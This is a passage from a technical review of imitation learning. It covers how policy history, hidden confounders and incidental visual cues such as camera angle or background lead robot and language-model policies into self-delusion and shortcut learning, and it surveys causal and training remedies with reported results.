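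Park and Levine's explanation is that the policies acted alike in familiar states but differently in new ones. To check this, they took the states each policy reached in its own rollouts on one task, used the script to compute a new plan from each state, and measured how far the policy's action was from the script's. This error on test-time states tracked success better than the validation error did. In a version with camera images, the two errors ranked a pair of policies in opposite orders. The measure is imperfect because it penalises a policy for choosing a different but equally good plan.

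The rescaling result favours the broader explanation over copying. Rescaling the inputs created no new shortcut, yet the choice of scale still determined how well the policy coped with unfamiliar states. If a change of units can have that effect, adding 24 past states could have it too, without any copying. Success also kept rising with network size up to about half a billion parameters, even though these policies received exact positions and did not have to interpret images. The flexible model required for Spencer and colleagues' easy regime may therefore have to be far larger than one would expect from the task.

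### Harm that hardly depends on what the history shows

*MOON* (2026) did alter the history during rollouts, but in navigation rather than manipulation. A simulated robot follows written directions through a building, using a vision-language model that outputs short chunks of steps and turns. The researchers tested four such policies. Once the robot was more than 2 metres from the intended route, they ran the policy twice from the same spot, once with its visual history and once with only the instruction and the current image.

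History helps a robot that is on its route but makes it harder for a lost one to recover. Clearing the history at 915 moments when a robot had left its route raised the success rate from 13.7 to 28.6 per cent. Clearing it for robots still on the route lowered the rate from 76.0 to 48.3 per cent. Both effects appeared in all four policies.

To test whether the misleading part of the history is the images collected since the wrong turn, the researchers replaced the history in several ways at 779 moments at least ten steps after the deviation. With the history cleared, the policies succeeded 26.3 per cent of the time at these moments.

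| History given to the policy | Success below clearing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Full history | 13.2 |
| Only the part up to the deviation | 10.0 |
| Full history in shuffled order | 13.0 |
| A history from another scene | 12.5 |
| Copies of the current image | 8.7 |
| Random noise | 7.7 |

Removing the off-route images recovered only about a quarter of the lost performance. About two thirds of the loss remained when every past image was replaced with a copy of the current one, and nearly three fifths remained when the past images were replaced with noise. Neither replacement shows what the robot did before, so most of the loss cannot come from the policy inferring past actions from the images.

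The researchers compared the policies with a planner that knew the shortest path, looking at states just after a forward step. When the robot had just left the route, the planner continued without turning in 1.9 per cent of cases. The policies did so in 48.1 per cent of cases with their history and 10.9 per cent without it. The researchers call this *behavioural inertia*. It resembles the copycat's failure to change course, but they suspect a different cue, the presence and length of the history itself, because in expert demonstrations a robot with a long history is on the right path. Consistent with this, the loss grew from 3.5 points with two remembered steps to 13.2 with all of them.

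There are two reasons for caution. A history made of noise is unlike anything in training and may itself harm performance. An empty history normally occurs only at the start of a run, so clearing the history may just make the policy act as it does there. Even on the route, policies with cleared histories turned more often than the planner, continuing straight in 20.4 per cent of cases compared with the planner's 31.0 per cent. A general tendency to turn would help a lost robot whether or not the policy had detected that it was lost.

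History is also only part of the problem, since even a perfect choice between keeping and clearing it would have left 65 per cent of the robots lost. *MOON*'s system therefore adds two small modules to a fifth policy. One clears the history when it detects that the robot is probably off course, and the other, trained by trial and error, then takes over. On a standard benchmark, clearing alone raised success from 63.8 to 65.6 per cent, and using both modules raised it to 69.0 per cent. Clearing at random moments lowered it to 58.2 per cent.

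### Networks that benefit from a longer history

Whether a longer history helps or harms can depend on the kind of network that processes it. Guan and colleagues compared two kinds on six long simulated tasks. A transformer, the standard design in language models, succeeded 68 per cent of the time with ten past observations, 62 per cent with twenty and 66 per cent with the full history. Mamba, which updates a compact running summary as each observation arrives, succeeded 53, 60 and 71 per cent of the time. The best Mamba version's 3-point lead over the best transformer is small enough to be chance, but Mamba improved steadily as the history grew, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. On a real robot, their full policy succeeded in 85 per cent of 20 attempts at the three-tap task, compared with 15 per cent for a similar policy that saw only recent observations.

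Designers of new systems still guard against relying too much on history. *ELMO* (2026) describes a flow-matching policy with a memory, trained to limit its reliance on the past. The paper gives the familiar reason that a network can reach a low loss by extrapolating recent movements.

*SimpleMemVLA* (2026) offers the clearest case of a policy using its history for the right reason. The policy receives its past as ordinary video. It succeeded in 58.3 and 70.0 per cent of trials on two tasks with a real two-armed robot, where the evidence it needed disappeared before it had to act. When the researchers masked one completed pick-and-place movement in the video, the policy's count of completed movements fell by exactly one. A policy that merely continued its latest motion or reacted to the length of its history would not be expected to respond this way.

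## When the expert knows something the imitator cannot see

In the previous section's tasks, the policy's history usually contained the evidence it needed, even if the policy used it badly. Sometimes the recordings omit that evidence. For example, a driver may react to the tail light of the car ahead, but the only recording comes from a drone whose camera does not capture the light. More demonstrations then do not help, because they all lack the same information. Such a learner cannot match the expert's rule, so it is never in the easy regime described by Spencer and colleagues.

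### Self-delusion

A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it. After training on an expert's actions and observations, it can act by drawing each action from its own predictions. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe how each action then joins the sequence, where the model can treat it as evidence of what the expert knew, even though the model chose it without that knowledge. They call this false inference *self-delusion*.

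Suppose that two hidden contexts, A and B, are equally likely, and that an informed expert picks the matching action 90 per cent of the time. The imitator does not know the context, so it picks at random. Say it picks A. If it treats that choice as evidence, Bayes' rule gives

P(context A | action A) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The imitator then picks A again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A second A raises its belief in context A to about 0.99, although it has learned nothing about the world. If it instead treats each A as its own intervention, do(A), its belief stays at 0.5 until it gets feedback.

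Feedback does not necessarily cure the delusion. Write θ for the context, a for the action and o for the outcome. The two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The second leaves out P(a | θ), the expert's tendency to choose a in context θ. Suppose now that a matching action succeeds 75 per cent of the time and a mismatched one 25 per cent. The imitator tries A and fails. With the second formula, its belief in context A falls to 0.25. With the first, the odds on A are 9 to 1 from the choice itself, and the failure cuts them only to 3 to 1. Every further failed A multiplies the odds by three again, so the imitator becomes surer of A the more often A fails.

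Ortega and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a gambling problem with five arms, of which the first paid out most often. In one run, the model that treated its actions as evidence pulled the third arm 19 times out of 20, although it won only five times. Of its other two runs, one settled on the best arm and the other mostly pulled the second arm. The model that treated its actions as interventions ended mainly on the best arm in all three runs. Three runs of each kind are only an illustration, but the difference is explicable because, in this set-up, a model that treats its actions as evidence doubles the odds of the chosen arm relative to any other even after a failed pull.

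The copycat car in the pedestrian example made the same mistake when it treated its own failure to brake as evidence that the road was clear. The hidden context was the pedestrian, whom the camera did not reliably show.

The remedy is to treat past actions as interventions and past observations as evidence. An ordinary trained network has no built-in way to do this, so Ortega and colleagues propose training it by *counterfactual teaching*. The learner predicts the expert's action, then draws its own action, which is added to the history. The expert, who knows the context, reveals what they would have done at that point, and the loss depends on the probability the learner gave to the expert's action. The learner's own actions carry no information about the context during this training, so the network learns not to infer the context from them.

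The procedure resembles DAgger but is used for a different reason. DAgger's advantage over plain cloning shrinks as the learner gets better at matching the expert, but the bias from a hidden context remains no matter how flexible the model is or how much data it has. Recordings alone do not allow counterfactual teaching, because once the learner departs from the recorded action, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that starts with the learner's action may come from a different context. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem.

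No delusion arises if the learner observes the context, because its action then gives it no new information about θ and the two formulas agree. In practice, the learner only needs observations that reveal the context almost completely. For example, a robot that can see which of two tasks is in front of it can infer little more about the task from its own movements.

### Do language models delude themselves?

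Ortega and colleagues illustrate the fault with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured something similar in real models. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words and had it keep a running total as they named words turn by turn. They planted varying numbers of wrong totals in the model's earlier answers. A later answer counted as correct if the model updated the preceding total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

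Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors in the history rose. It also fell somewhat when the history had no errors, so the length of the conversation caused part of the drop. Larger models were still affected by earlier errors, but models that reasoned before answering were not.

This shows that a model's apparent past output can change its next output, but it is weak evidence for self-delusion as Ortega and colleagues define it. The models had the dictionary, the words and the preceding total, so nothing about the task was hidden. The only thing left to infer was what sort of writer had produced the answers. A model that inferred a careless writer from its own errors, and so predicted more errors, would be deluding itself about the writer. But it might instead be continuing a pattern, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. A direct test would use a task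 with a hidden context and compare how the model responds to the same action when an informed person chose it and when the model chose it at random.

The benchmark *ASIWorld* (2026) shows a different kind of failure in language-model agents playing a survival game. Most of the agents eventually recovered from errors that the game reported, though often after much trial and error. They did worse when nothing signalled a problem, and sometimes left out the last steps of a long procedure. They had read about these steps, so leaving them out was a failure to retain detail rather than a false inference from their own actions.

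### When imitation can succeed

Treating actions as interventions prevents false inferences but does not supply the missing knowledge. Whether an imitator needs that knowledge depends on what else the hidden variable affects.

The drone example comes from Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*. A driver chooses an acceleration X after seeing the tail light L of the car ahead, and the light also bears on how well the choice turns out, Y. In its smallest form the graph is

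X ← L → Y, together with X → Y.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a numerical example of this version. The car ahead slows half the time, and the driver accelerates exactly when it does not, scoring 1 every time. A clone that cannot see the brake light learns only that the driver accelerates half the time. It therefore accelerates at random half the time and scores 0.5 on average, even though it has copied the recorded behaviour perfectly. In Zhang and colleagues' fuller version, the clone also sees speeds and positions, but the scores are the same.

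The *imitation backdoor condition* identifies the cases in which this cannot happen. A backdoor path is a route through the graph from the action to the outcome that begins with an arrow into the action. The imitator needs a set Z of variables that it can observe before acting and that blocks every such path. In symbols, Z must satisfy

(Y ⊥ X | Z) in the graph G with all arrows out of X removed,

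where ⊥ means that no open path connects the two variables once Z is known. Removing X → Y from the small graph leaves X ← L → Y. Only L could block that path, and the imitator cannot see L, so the condition fails. If the drone recorded the light, Z = {L} would satisfy it.

The condition also holds if the arrow from L to Y is missing. Suppose a driver chooses between two equally good lanes according to the song on the radio. A clone that cannot hear the radio but uses each lane equally often will do just as well. A hidden cause of the expert's action is therefore harmless unless it also affects the outcome other than through that action.

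Zhang and colleagues prove that if one knows only the graph, the imitator is guaranteed to be able to match the expert if and only if a suitable set Z exists. The imitating policy is then π(x | z) = P(x | z), which is ordinary behavioural cloning with Z as the input. Without such a set, no single method works for every set of probabilities compatible with the graph. Imitation may still succeed for particular probabilities, and they show how to make use of that.

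Choosing the wrong inputs may do little harm on average. Bareinboim and colleagues drew 10,000 random models for each of four small graphs. On the three graphs where imitation is possible, cloning with the right inputs came within about 0.05 per cent of the expert's performance on average, and cloning with the worst choice of inputs came within 0.27 per cent. On the fourth graph, where the condition fails, cloning still came within 0.19 per cent on average. The theorem guarantees against bad cases, such as the tail-light example, which random models seldom resemble.

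*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) applies the condition to each action in a series, starting from the last. An action passes if the imitator has a blocking set for it, or if the action no longer affects the outcome once the later actions follow the imitator's policy. A later action can therefore make up for an earlier one that the imitator could not copy.

### A compass in the wind

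Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, tested the sequential condition on simulated robots that walk through mazes. In one task, a four-legged "ant" has to reach a goal in a wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing. The imitator does not, but it has a compass that the wind disturbs. The relevant path is

outcome ← wind → compass ← heading → action.

Knowing a variable in the middle of a path usually blocks the path. The compass is an exception because both arrows point into it. If it reads east, learning that the wind did not push it there makes it more likely that the robot faces east. Including the compass among the inputs therefore connects wind and heading, and opens a path that was closed. The imitator may learn that the expert turns right when the compass points east, a rule that depends on the wind during the demonstrations. The condition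 excludes the compass and keeps the robot's position, joint angles and velocities. Strictly, the hidden heading still breaks the condition for exact imitation, so a policy with these inputs can only approximate the expert.

Runs in these mazes last 1,000 or 2,000 steps. The exact calculation is impractical for runs that long, and the sets of inputs grow with every step. Tagor and colleagues instead solve the problem for a short window of k + 1 steps and slide the window along the run. They prove this is correct if no influence, including hidden confounding, reaches back more than k steps and the causal structure is the same at every step.

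The experiments combined the selected inputs with several learning methods, including behavioural cloning, SQIL and IQ-Learn. SQIL rewards the learner for transitions found in the expert's data and gives no reward for the learner's own transitions. IQ-Learn infers how valuable each action must be to explain the expert's behaviour. Both let the learner practise in the simulator, so it can learn to recover from its mistakes. The table gives success rates in per cent. "Selected" means the inputs that the condition allows, and "all" means everything the imitator can observe.

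| Task | Expert | Cloning, selected | SQIL, selected | IQ-Learn, selected | Cloning, all | SQIL, all | IQ-Learn, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

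In the humanoid tasks, earth tremors and a vibration sensor replace the wind and the compass. In the ant mazes, cloning often succeeded without the misleading sensor and never succeeded with it. In the large humanoid maze, even the expert rarely succeeded, and the difference between cloning with and without the sensor could be due to chance.

These failures appeared only after the researchers changed the wind or the tremors. While conditions matched those of the demonstrations, the methods that used every input performed about as well as those with selected inputs, and sometimes seemed to do better. The theorem concerns matching the expert in an unchanged environment, where the compass did no visible harm, whereas the table shows a shortcut that failed when conditions changed.

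A bigger sequence model would still have used the compass, because training rewards a model for predicting the expert's action from all its inputs, and the compass helps with that prediction. A more capable model estimates the relationship more accurately, so there is no reason to expect it to use the compass less. A longer history adds more compass readings. It can also help if past positions and movements reveal the heading so well that the compass adds nothing, but the training loss does not penalise a model for using both. Recordings made under one wind pattern cannot show which relationships will hold under another. In these experiments, the researchers supplied that knowledge through the causal graph.

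The length of the window mattered too. In the large ant maze, most methods did best with between 1 and 10 past steps. With 100 steps, SQIL and IQ-Learn collapsed even though the compass was excluded, while cloning held up.

### Using old history as an instrument

Some variables hidden from the imitator are also hidden from the expert. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) treat both kinds of hidden variable together in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*. In an example from their conference slides, a drone pilot steers around a no-fly zone that is on the pilot's map but not in the recordings, while gusts that nobody measures push the drone about. An imitator should try to infer the influence of the no-fly zone and avoid copying the effects of the gusts.

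An invented example shows why gusts mislead a clone. Let d be the sideways offset the drone has left over from earlier in its flight, and g the latest gust. They are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The drone's position is p = d + g. The pilot means to cancel the whole offset, a movement of −p, but the gust also pushes the movement itself, so the recorded action is

a = −p + g = −d.

A clone that sees only p learns the best straight-line fit, a = −0.5p, and corrects half as strongly as the pilot intends. A clone that also sees d does worse in one respect, because it learns the rule a = −d, which fits the recordings perfectly but never corrects for the latest gust.

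An *instrumental variable* solves this. It affects the input, is unrelated to the hidden noise, and affects the action only through the input. Here d meets all three conditions. When d rises by 1, the position rises by 1 on average and the action falls by 1. Dividing the change in action by the change in position gives −1, which is the pilot's intended rule.

Shao and colleagues use the history up to k steps ago as the instrument. Let h_t be the whole history at step t. They look for a policy π that satisfies

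E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0.

The policy's errors must average to zero for any older history. The algorithm trains one network to generate continuations of a history from k steps ago, and a second to learn the policy from those continuations instead of the recorded ones.

The method needs strong assumptions. The noise must be independent of the noise k steps earlier and must simply add to the expert's intended action. The user must know k or an upper limit on it, and generally cannot confirm either from data. The older history must also still predict the present, which it does less well as k grows. Shao and colleagues warn that the method does not suit some fields, such as healthcare, where hidden influences typically do more than add to the action.

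Under these assumptions and a few technical ones, they prove that the learned policy's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

T²(c · ε · ν + 2δ).

Here T is the number of steps, ε is the remaining error in the equation above, ν measures how weak the instrument is, c depends on the noise, and δ measures how much of the expert's private knowledge cannot be inferred from the history. The T² factor is the familiar worst case for cloning when the learner cannot query the expert.

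In a simulated ticket-pricing task and on three simulated robots, the method did better than cloning with or without history, neither of which learned anything useful. Its lead shrank as k rose from 1 to 20. In the pricing task with k at 20, it did only slightly better than a method that ignored the expert's private knowledge, because history that old revealed little about current demand.

The method removes the effect of the gusts but does not appear to remove self-delusion. Its target policy infers the expert's private knowledge from a history that includes past actions. In a rollout, those actions are the policy's own, but the equation has no do() to mark this.

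A related problem arises when the learner has a faulty measurement of what the expert knew. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) gives the example of a driver who senses how slippery the road is, while the learner gets only noisy signals such as wheel slip. Those signals are worth using as long as the sensors stay the same. But if the sensors or the conditions change, a cloned policy can go wrong whether it uses the signals or ignores them, and more demonstrations do not remove the bias.

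CausIL is a method for estimating the action the expert would most often choose if the visible state were set to a given value and the hidden state varied as it does in the population. It uses the noisy signal and the previous visible state as two separate clues to the hidden state, and both must be informative enough about it. In a test on intensive-care records, CausIL had lower error than cloning when the patients or the measurements changed. The vital signs were real, but the researchers simulated the doctors' decisions, so the test does not show that real doctors' decisions fit the method's assumptions.

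### What robustness implies about causal knowledge

All these methods need someone to supply causal knowledge or assumptions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that a sufficiently robust agent must have acquired causal knowledge. Their agent makes one decision and receives a score, and its *regret* is the difference between its expected score and the best possible one. The agent faces many shifts, each an intervention on the variables of its environment, and it knows which shift has occurred.

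If the agent decides optimally under every such shift, then for almost all tasks an outsider could reconstruct the causal graph from its decisions alone. The reconstruction includes every variable that influences the score, even those the agent cannot observe, along with their probabilities. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions for all these shifts.

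The proof mixes interventions and finds the mixture at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a doctor gains a point for treating a sick patient, loses one for treating a healthy patient, and scores nothing for leaving a patient untreated. Everyone in one ward has received a drug that causes the disease with probability p, which we do not know. Everyone in another ward has been cured. The doctor is told that a patient comes from the first ward with probability q and otherwise from the second. The patient is sick with probability qp, so an optimal doctor starts treating when qp passes one half. If the doctor starts treating as q rises past 0.625, then p must be 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. We can work out the drug's effect from the doctor's decisions, so the doctor must have known it.

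An imitator cannot learn to be robust to every shift from recordings of a single environment alone, unless further assumptions settle the causal structure. Two variables can show the same correlation whichever one causes the other, but the right response to a shift may depend on which is the cause.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It requires robustness to interventions on all the variables in the environment, far more than anyone requires of a robot. An agent that copes with a smaller set of shifts may need only part of the causal model. For example, a maze robot can cope with a change of wind by ignoring its compass. The proof also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment used to score them, such as classifying an image. It does not cover driving or robot control, where actions change what happens next, although Richens and Everitt expect that it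 can be extended.

The theorem shows that the agent's decisions across all the shifts hold the same information as a causal graph, but it does not show that a network contains such a graph in any recognisable form. It also does not show that training on many environments will produce such an agent, because if the training data fit more than one causal structure, no training method can recover the correct one from them.

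## Incidental cues in what a policy sees

In the example of the compass in the wind, the misleading cue was in the imitator's present observation, not its past. Most such cues are more ordinary. A laboratory usually films a task from one camera position, against one background, with the objects in roughly the same places, and a policy can learn to recognise the task from any of these. Like the bowl beside the coffee cup, these cues do not depend on what the policy does, so the policy may work well until somebody moves the camera or asks for a different task.

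### When the scene gives the task away

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a robot policy built on a network that has already learned to relate images to text. It receives camera images v and a written instruction ℓ, and outputs actions a. The instruction should decide which of several possible tasks the robot performs, but training teaches the policy to use it only where the images leave the task open. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as an inequality:

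I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side is the information that the action and the instruction share beyond what the images reveal. The right side is the uncertainty that remains about the instruction once the images are known. If the instruction is always "open the cabinet" when a cabinet is in view, the right side is zero and the instruction adds nothing to the prediction.

To see how often this happens, Lian and colleagues trained policies without instructions. On 24 simulated household tasks, such a policy succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.8 per cent for one that received instructions. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks in four suites. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the same suites but took three already trained VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, and deleted the instruction only at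 test time. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| LIBERO suite | Trained with instructions | Trained without | OpenVLA-OFT, instruction deleted | π0.5, instruction deleted | π0, instruction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 | 83.2 | 68.2 | 28.0 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 56.6 | 26.8 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 71.6 | 15.6 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 3.4 |

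In the Goal suite, ten tasks share one scene, so a policy that always performed the same task would score about 10 per cent. In the other suites, the scene nearly always identifies the task, so a high score is no evidence that a policy uses its instructions.

The first two columns show that a policy can perform the tasks without instructions, but they don't show that an ordinary VLA ignores them. In another test by Lian and colleagues, policies trained on real recordings had to act in simulated scenes that looked different. The policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while a standard VLA succeeded 55.2 per cent of the time, so the instruction evidently mattered there.

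Fang and colleagues' main test gives the robot a new but feasible instruction in a familiar scene. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4 per cent of trials and the old task, which it had not been told to do, in 78.6 per cent. The corresponding figures were 9.6 and 45.0 per cent for π0, and 13.2 and 60.9 per cent for π0.5. The policies had seen few or no demonstrations of the new tasks in those scenes, so their low success could partly reflect a lack of skill. Lack of skill less easily explains why they carried out the old task instead. When the researchers removed the old task's object from one group of scenes, average success on the new tasks rose from 20 to 40 per cent.

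Both groups propose ways to give the instruction more weight. Fang and colleagues compute the action with and without the instruction and exaggerate the difference, which raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13.2 to at most 21.7 per cent. Lian and colleagues reward the policy in training for actions from which the instruction can be inferred better than from the scene alone. This raised success in the unfamiliar simulated scenes from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent, but the method can only work where the training scenes do not fully determine the instruction.

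### Why a million demonstrations may not be enough

Open X-Embodiment, a robot dataset that many VLAs train on, pools over a million recorded episodes from many laboratories. Yet when Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, told three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, all three reached for a can of Coke. The recordings of the spoon task and the Coke task came from different laboratories.

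Xing and colleagues blame the structure of the collection. Most of its sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks, and their images are far less varied than those in ordinary image datasets. The sub-datasets also barely overlap, with only 165 of the 182,158 distinct task instructions occurring in more than one. A policy can therefore identify from the scene which laboratory made a recording, which leaves only a handful of possible tasks.

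Formally, a policy observes task-relevant factors u, such as the instruction and the target's position, and irrelevant factors v, such as the viewpoint and background. The right action depends only on u. A policy has learned a shortcut if its action also depends on v. It can learn one when u and v are statistically dependent in the training data, meaning p(u, v) ≠ p(u)p(v).

Suppose two laboratories pool equal numbers of recordings. Within each laboratory, task and viewpoint vary independently, but the two have no task or viewpoint in common. Xing and colleagues measure the link between task and viewpoint on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other), and prove that

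2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4).

C is the variety of tasks plus the variety of viewpoints within each laboratory, summed over laboratories and measured in bits. A single value counts as 0 bits, and four equally common values count as 2. The link is 1 when each laboratory has one task and one viewpoint (C = 0), and it falls to one third when each has four of both (C = 8).

In both cases, the viewpoint provides exactly one bit of information, which identifies the laboratory that made the recording. But when each laboratory has four tasks, knowing the laboratory is no longer enough to identify the task, so the policy has to use the instruction. Adding only viewpoints would also lower the score, but the viewpoint would still reveal just as much about the task.

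A second formula is wrong as stated because its proof assumes that shared tasks and viewpoints are equally common in both laboratories. According to the formula, the link weakens as the laboratories share more tasks and viewpoints, and vanishes when they share all of them. Suppose both laboratories record tasks A and B with left and right cameras. The first uses task A and the left camera 90 per cent of the time each, and the second does the same with task B and the right camera. The formula gives zero because the laboratories share every task and viewpoint, but 82 per cent of left-camera recordings across both laboratories show task A. Sharing tasks helps most when the laboratories record them in similar proportions.

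Xing and colleagues tested the main idea on a real robot arm by fine-tuning π0 on two tasks, each filmed by a different camera, and then swapping the cameras. People watched the videos and scored each trial 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 0 for none.

| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
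| Plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus synthetic images of each task from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object connected the two camera views because its instruction appeared with both, even though neither original task was recorded from the other task's camera. If the third object makes up half of each camera's recordings, the link between task and camera falls from 1 to 0.4. There were only ten trials per condition, but the effect is large.

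Simulated experiments with three kinds of policy gave similar results. Policies relied less on the viewpoint when each sub-dataset covered a wider range of viewpoints, or when the two sub-datasets' ranges were closer together. More object positions helped the two policies that received instructions but not the one that received only images. But when the researchers gave each task its own viewpoint, raising the number of viewpoints from two to ten, one policy's success on swapped pairs fell to zero.

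Backgrounds and tasks can become correlated by accident. In one sub-dataset of Open X-Embodiment, the background changed as people moved about the laboratory, and the tasks changed over the same period. More data of that sort strengthens the false link between them. It helps when tasks and backgrounds vary independently within each sub-dataset, and when different sub-datasets share some of both. Xing and colleagues recommend keeping fixed anything a laboratory cannot vary independently.

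They also suggest why policies rely more on the scene than on the text. The sub-datasets differ much more in their images than in their instructions, and a simple linear model first learns from whichever input varies most. This fits Park and Levine's finding that merely rescaling a policy's inputs can change its success.

### The same data, different models

Whether a policy follows the scene depends on more than the data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on the same two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own angle, and then swapped the angles. They counted a shortcut whenever the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl. With widely separated angles, π0 and π0.5 took the shortcut in 99 and 100 per cent of trials, while SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did.

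Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language network usually made the policy worse, and the network that π0 uses made it the most prone to shortcuts. The network with the best general benchmark scores also produced a policy with a high shortcut rate. A more capable network therefore does not necessarily make a robot policy better at following instructions.

A policy that resists one cue may still follow another. A version of SmolVLA not previously trained on robot actions took the shortcut in 17 per cent of trials when the cue was the camera angle, and in every trial in another simulator, where the cue was the background colour.

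To find where the shortcut enters, the researchers blocked the action part of three models from reading the images, one layer at a time. In the early layers, the images shifted the planned action towards the task that usually went with the scene. In SmolVLA, the instruction shifted it back in later layers. In the models prone to shortcuts, this correction was weak or went in the wrong direction.

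Their remedy, *task scrubbing*, adds a small classifier trained to identify the task from the image features, and trains the visual part of the policy to make that classifier fail. The table shows average results in per cent over three training runs, before and after scrubbing.

| Model | Shortcuts with angles swapped | Success with angles swapped | Success with familiar angles |
|---|---|---|---|
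| SmolVLA | 0 → 0 | 10 → 73 | 62 → 74 |
| MiniVLA | 100 → 0 | 0 → 26 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 99 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 100 → 28 | 0 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

SmolVLA's first row shows that a policy can avoid the shortcut and still fail. Before scrubbing, SmolVLA never went for the wrong bowl but completed only 10 per cent of the swapped tasks.

Scrubbing does not erase the cue, since a new classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task from the image features. Gerigk and colleagues think the features kept changing during training, which made the instruction a more stable signal. Penalising attention to the images worked less well, and π0 still took the shortcut in 68 per cent of trials.

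On a real robot, a variant of SmolVLA learned to move a green cup to the right and a purple cup to the left, with a blue towel behind the purple one. When the instruction conflicted with these cues, it succeeded 0 per cent of the time without scrubbing and 100 per cent with it, based on one training run of each kind. Even with scrubbing, one of π0.5's three simulated runs took the shortcut about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers chose the strength of scrubbing for each model partly by its success on swapped pairs, which requires knowing the misleading cue. All the experiments involved just two tasks.

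### Predicting the task without the viewpoint

Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead (DILL) tries to teach the policy in advance which visual differences do not matter. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, first alter robot videos by changing the viewpoint, background, lighting or image quality. One network learns to give the same code to two altered versions of the same clip. Another learns to give the same code to different clips altered in the same way. The first code should then describe the task, and the second the video's appearance. The policy learns to predict the task code of the next stretch of video. It acts on that prediction and on a summary of the present scene. Training tries to remove the appearance code from that summary.

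The test again swaps viewpoints, this time between two groups of five tasks. Figures are in per cent.

| Policy | Success, familiar pairs | Success, swapped pairs | Performs the wrong group's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VLA | 68 | 0 | 73 |
| Trained on the altered videos as well | 82 | 2 | 69 |
| Also predicts ordinary video features | 76 | 0 | 65 |
| DILL without the prediction | 50 | 62 | 3 |
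| Full DILL | 66 | 58 | 5 |

Despite its name, DILL does not need to look ahead to remove the shortcut. Predicting ordinary video features did not help, and DILL without the prediction did about as well on swapped pairs as the full method. On a real robot, a version that used the present task code instead of the future one followed swapped instructions 83.3 per cent of the time, against 80.2 per cent for full DILL and 29.7 per cent for the standard VLA. Looking ahead may help in other ways. Full DILL did better on familiar pairs in simulation, and about 5 points better on the real robot when the researchers disturbed the image, though the 5-point lead is within the reported margins of error.

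The second row is consistent with Xing and colleagues' success with synthetic viewpoints, because the two groups altered different data. Xing and colleagues altered the recordings that tied each task to a camera. Kim and colleagues altered videos from other datasets, and their final training data still showed each group of tasks from one side only, so the policy learned the link between task and viewpoint.

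On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting, background or image noise in LIBERO tasks, DILL averaged 69.1 per cent, 11.4 points above the best competing method, OpenVLA-OFT. Its lead comes from camera changes (68.4 against 10.4 per cent) and noise (68.7 against 49.9). OpenVLA-OFT did better with changed lighting and backgrounds and on the original tasks (95.3 against 81.6 per cent on the latter). DILL's training included alterations of the same general kinds, but this cannot fully explain its result, because a standard VLA trained on the same altered videos averaged only 38.2 per cent.

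### When a robot relies on its own joints

Robot policies usually receive readings of the robot's joint angles and hand position, called its *proprioceptive state*. These readings are precise, but a policy can use them as a shortcut. If every demonstration uses the same table, the hand always closes at the same height, and the policy can learn to close the hand when it reaches that height instead of when it reaches the object.

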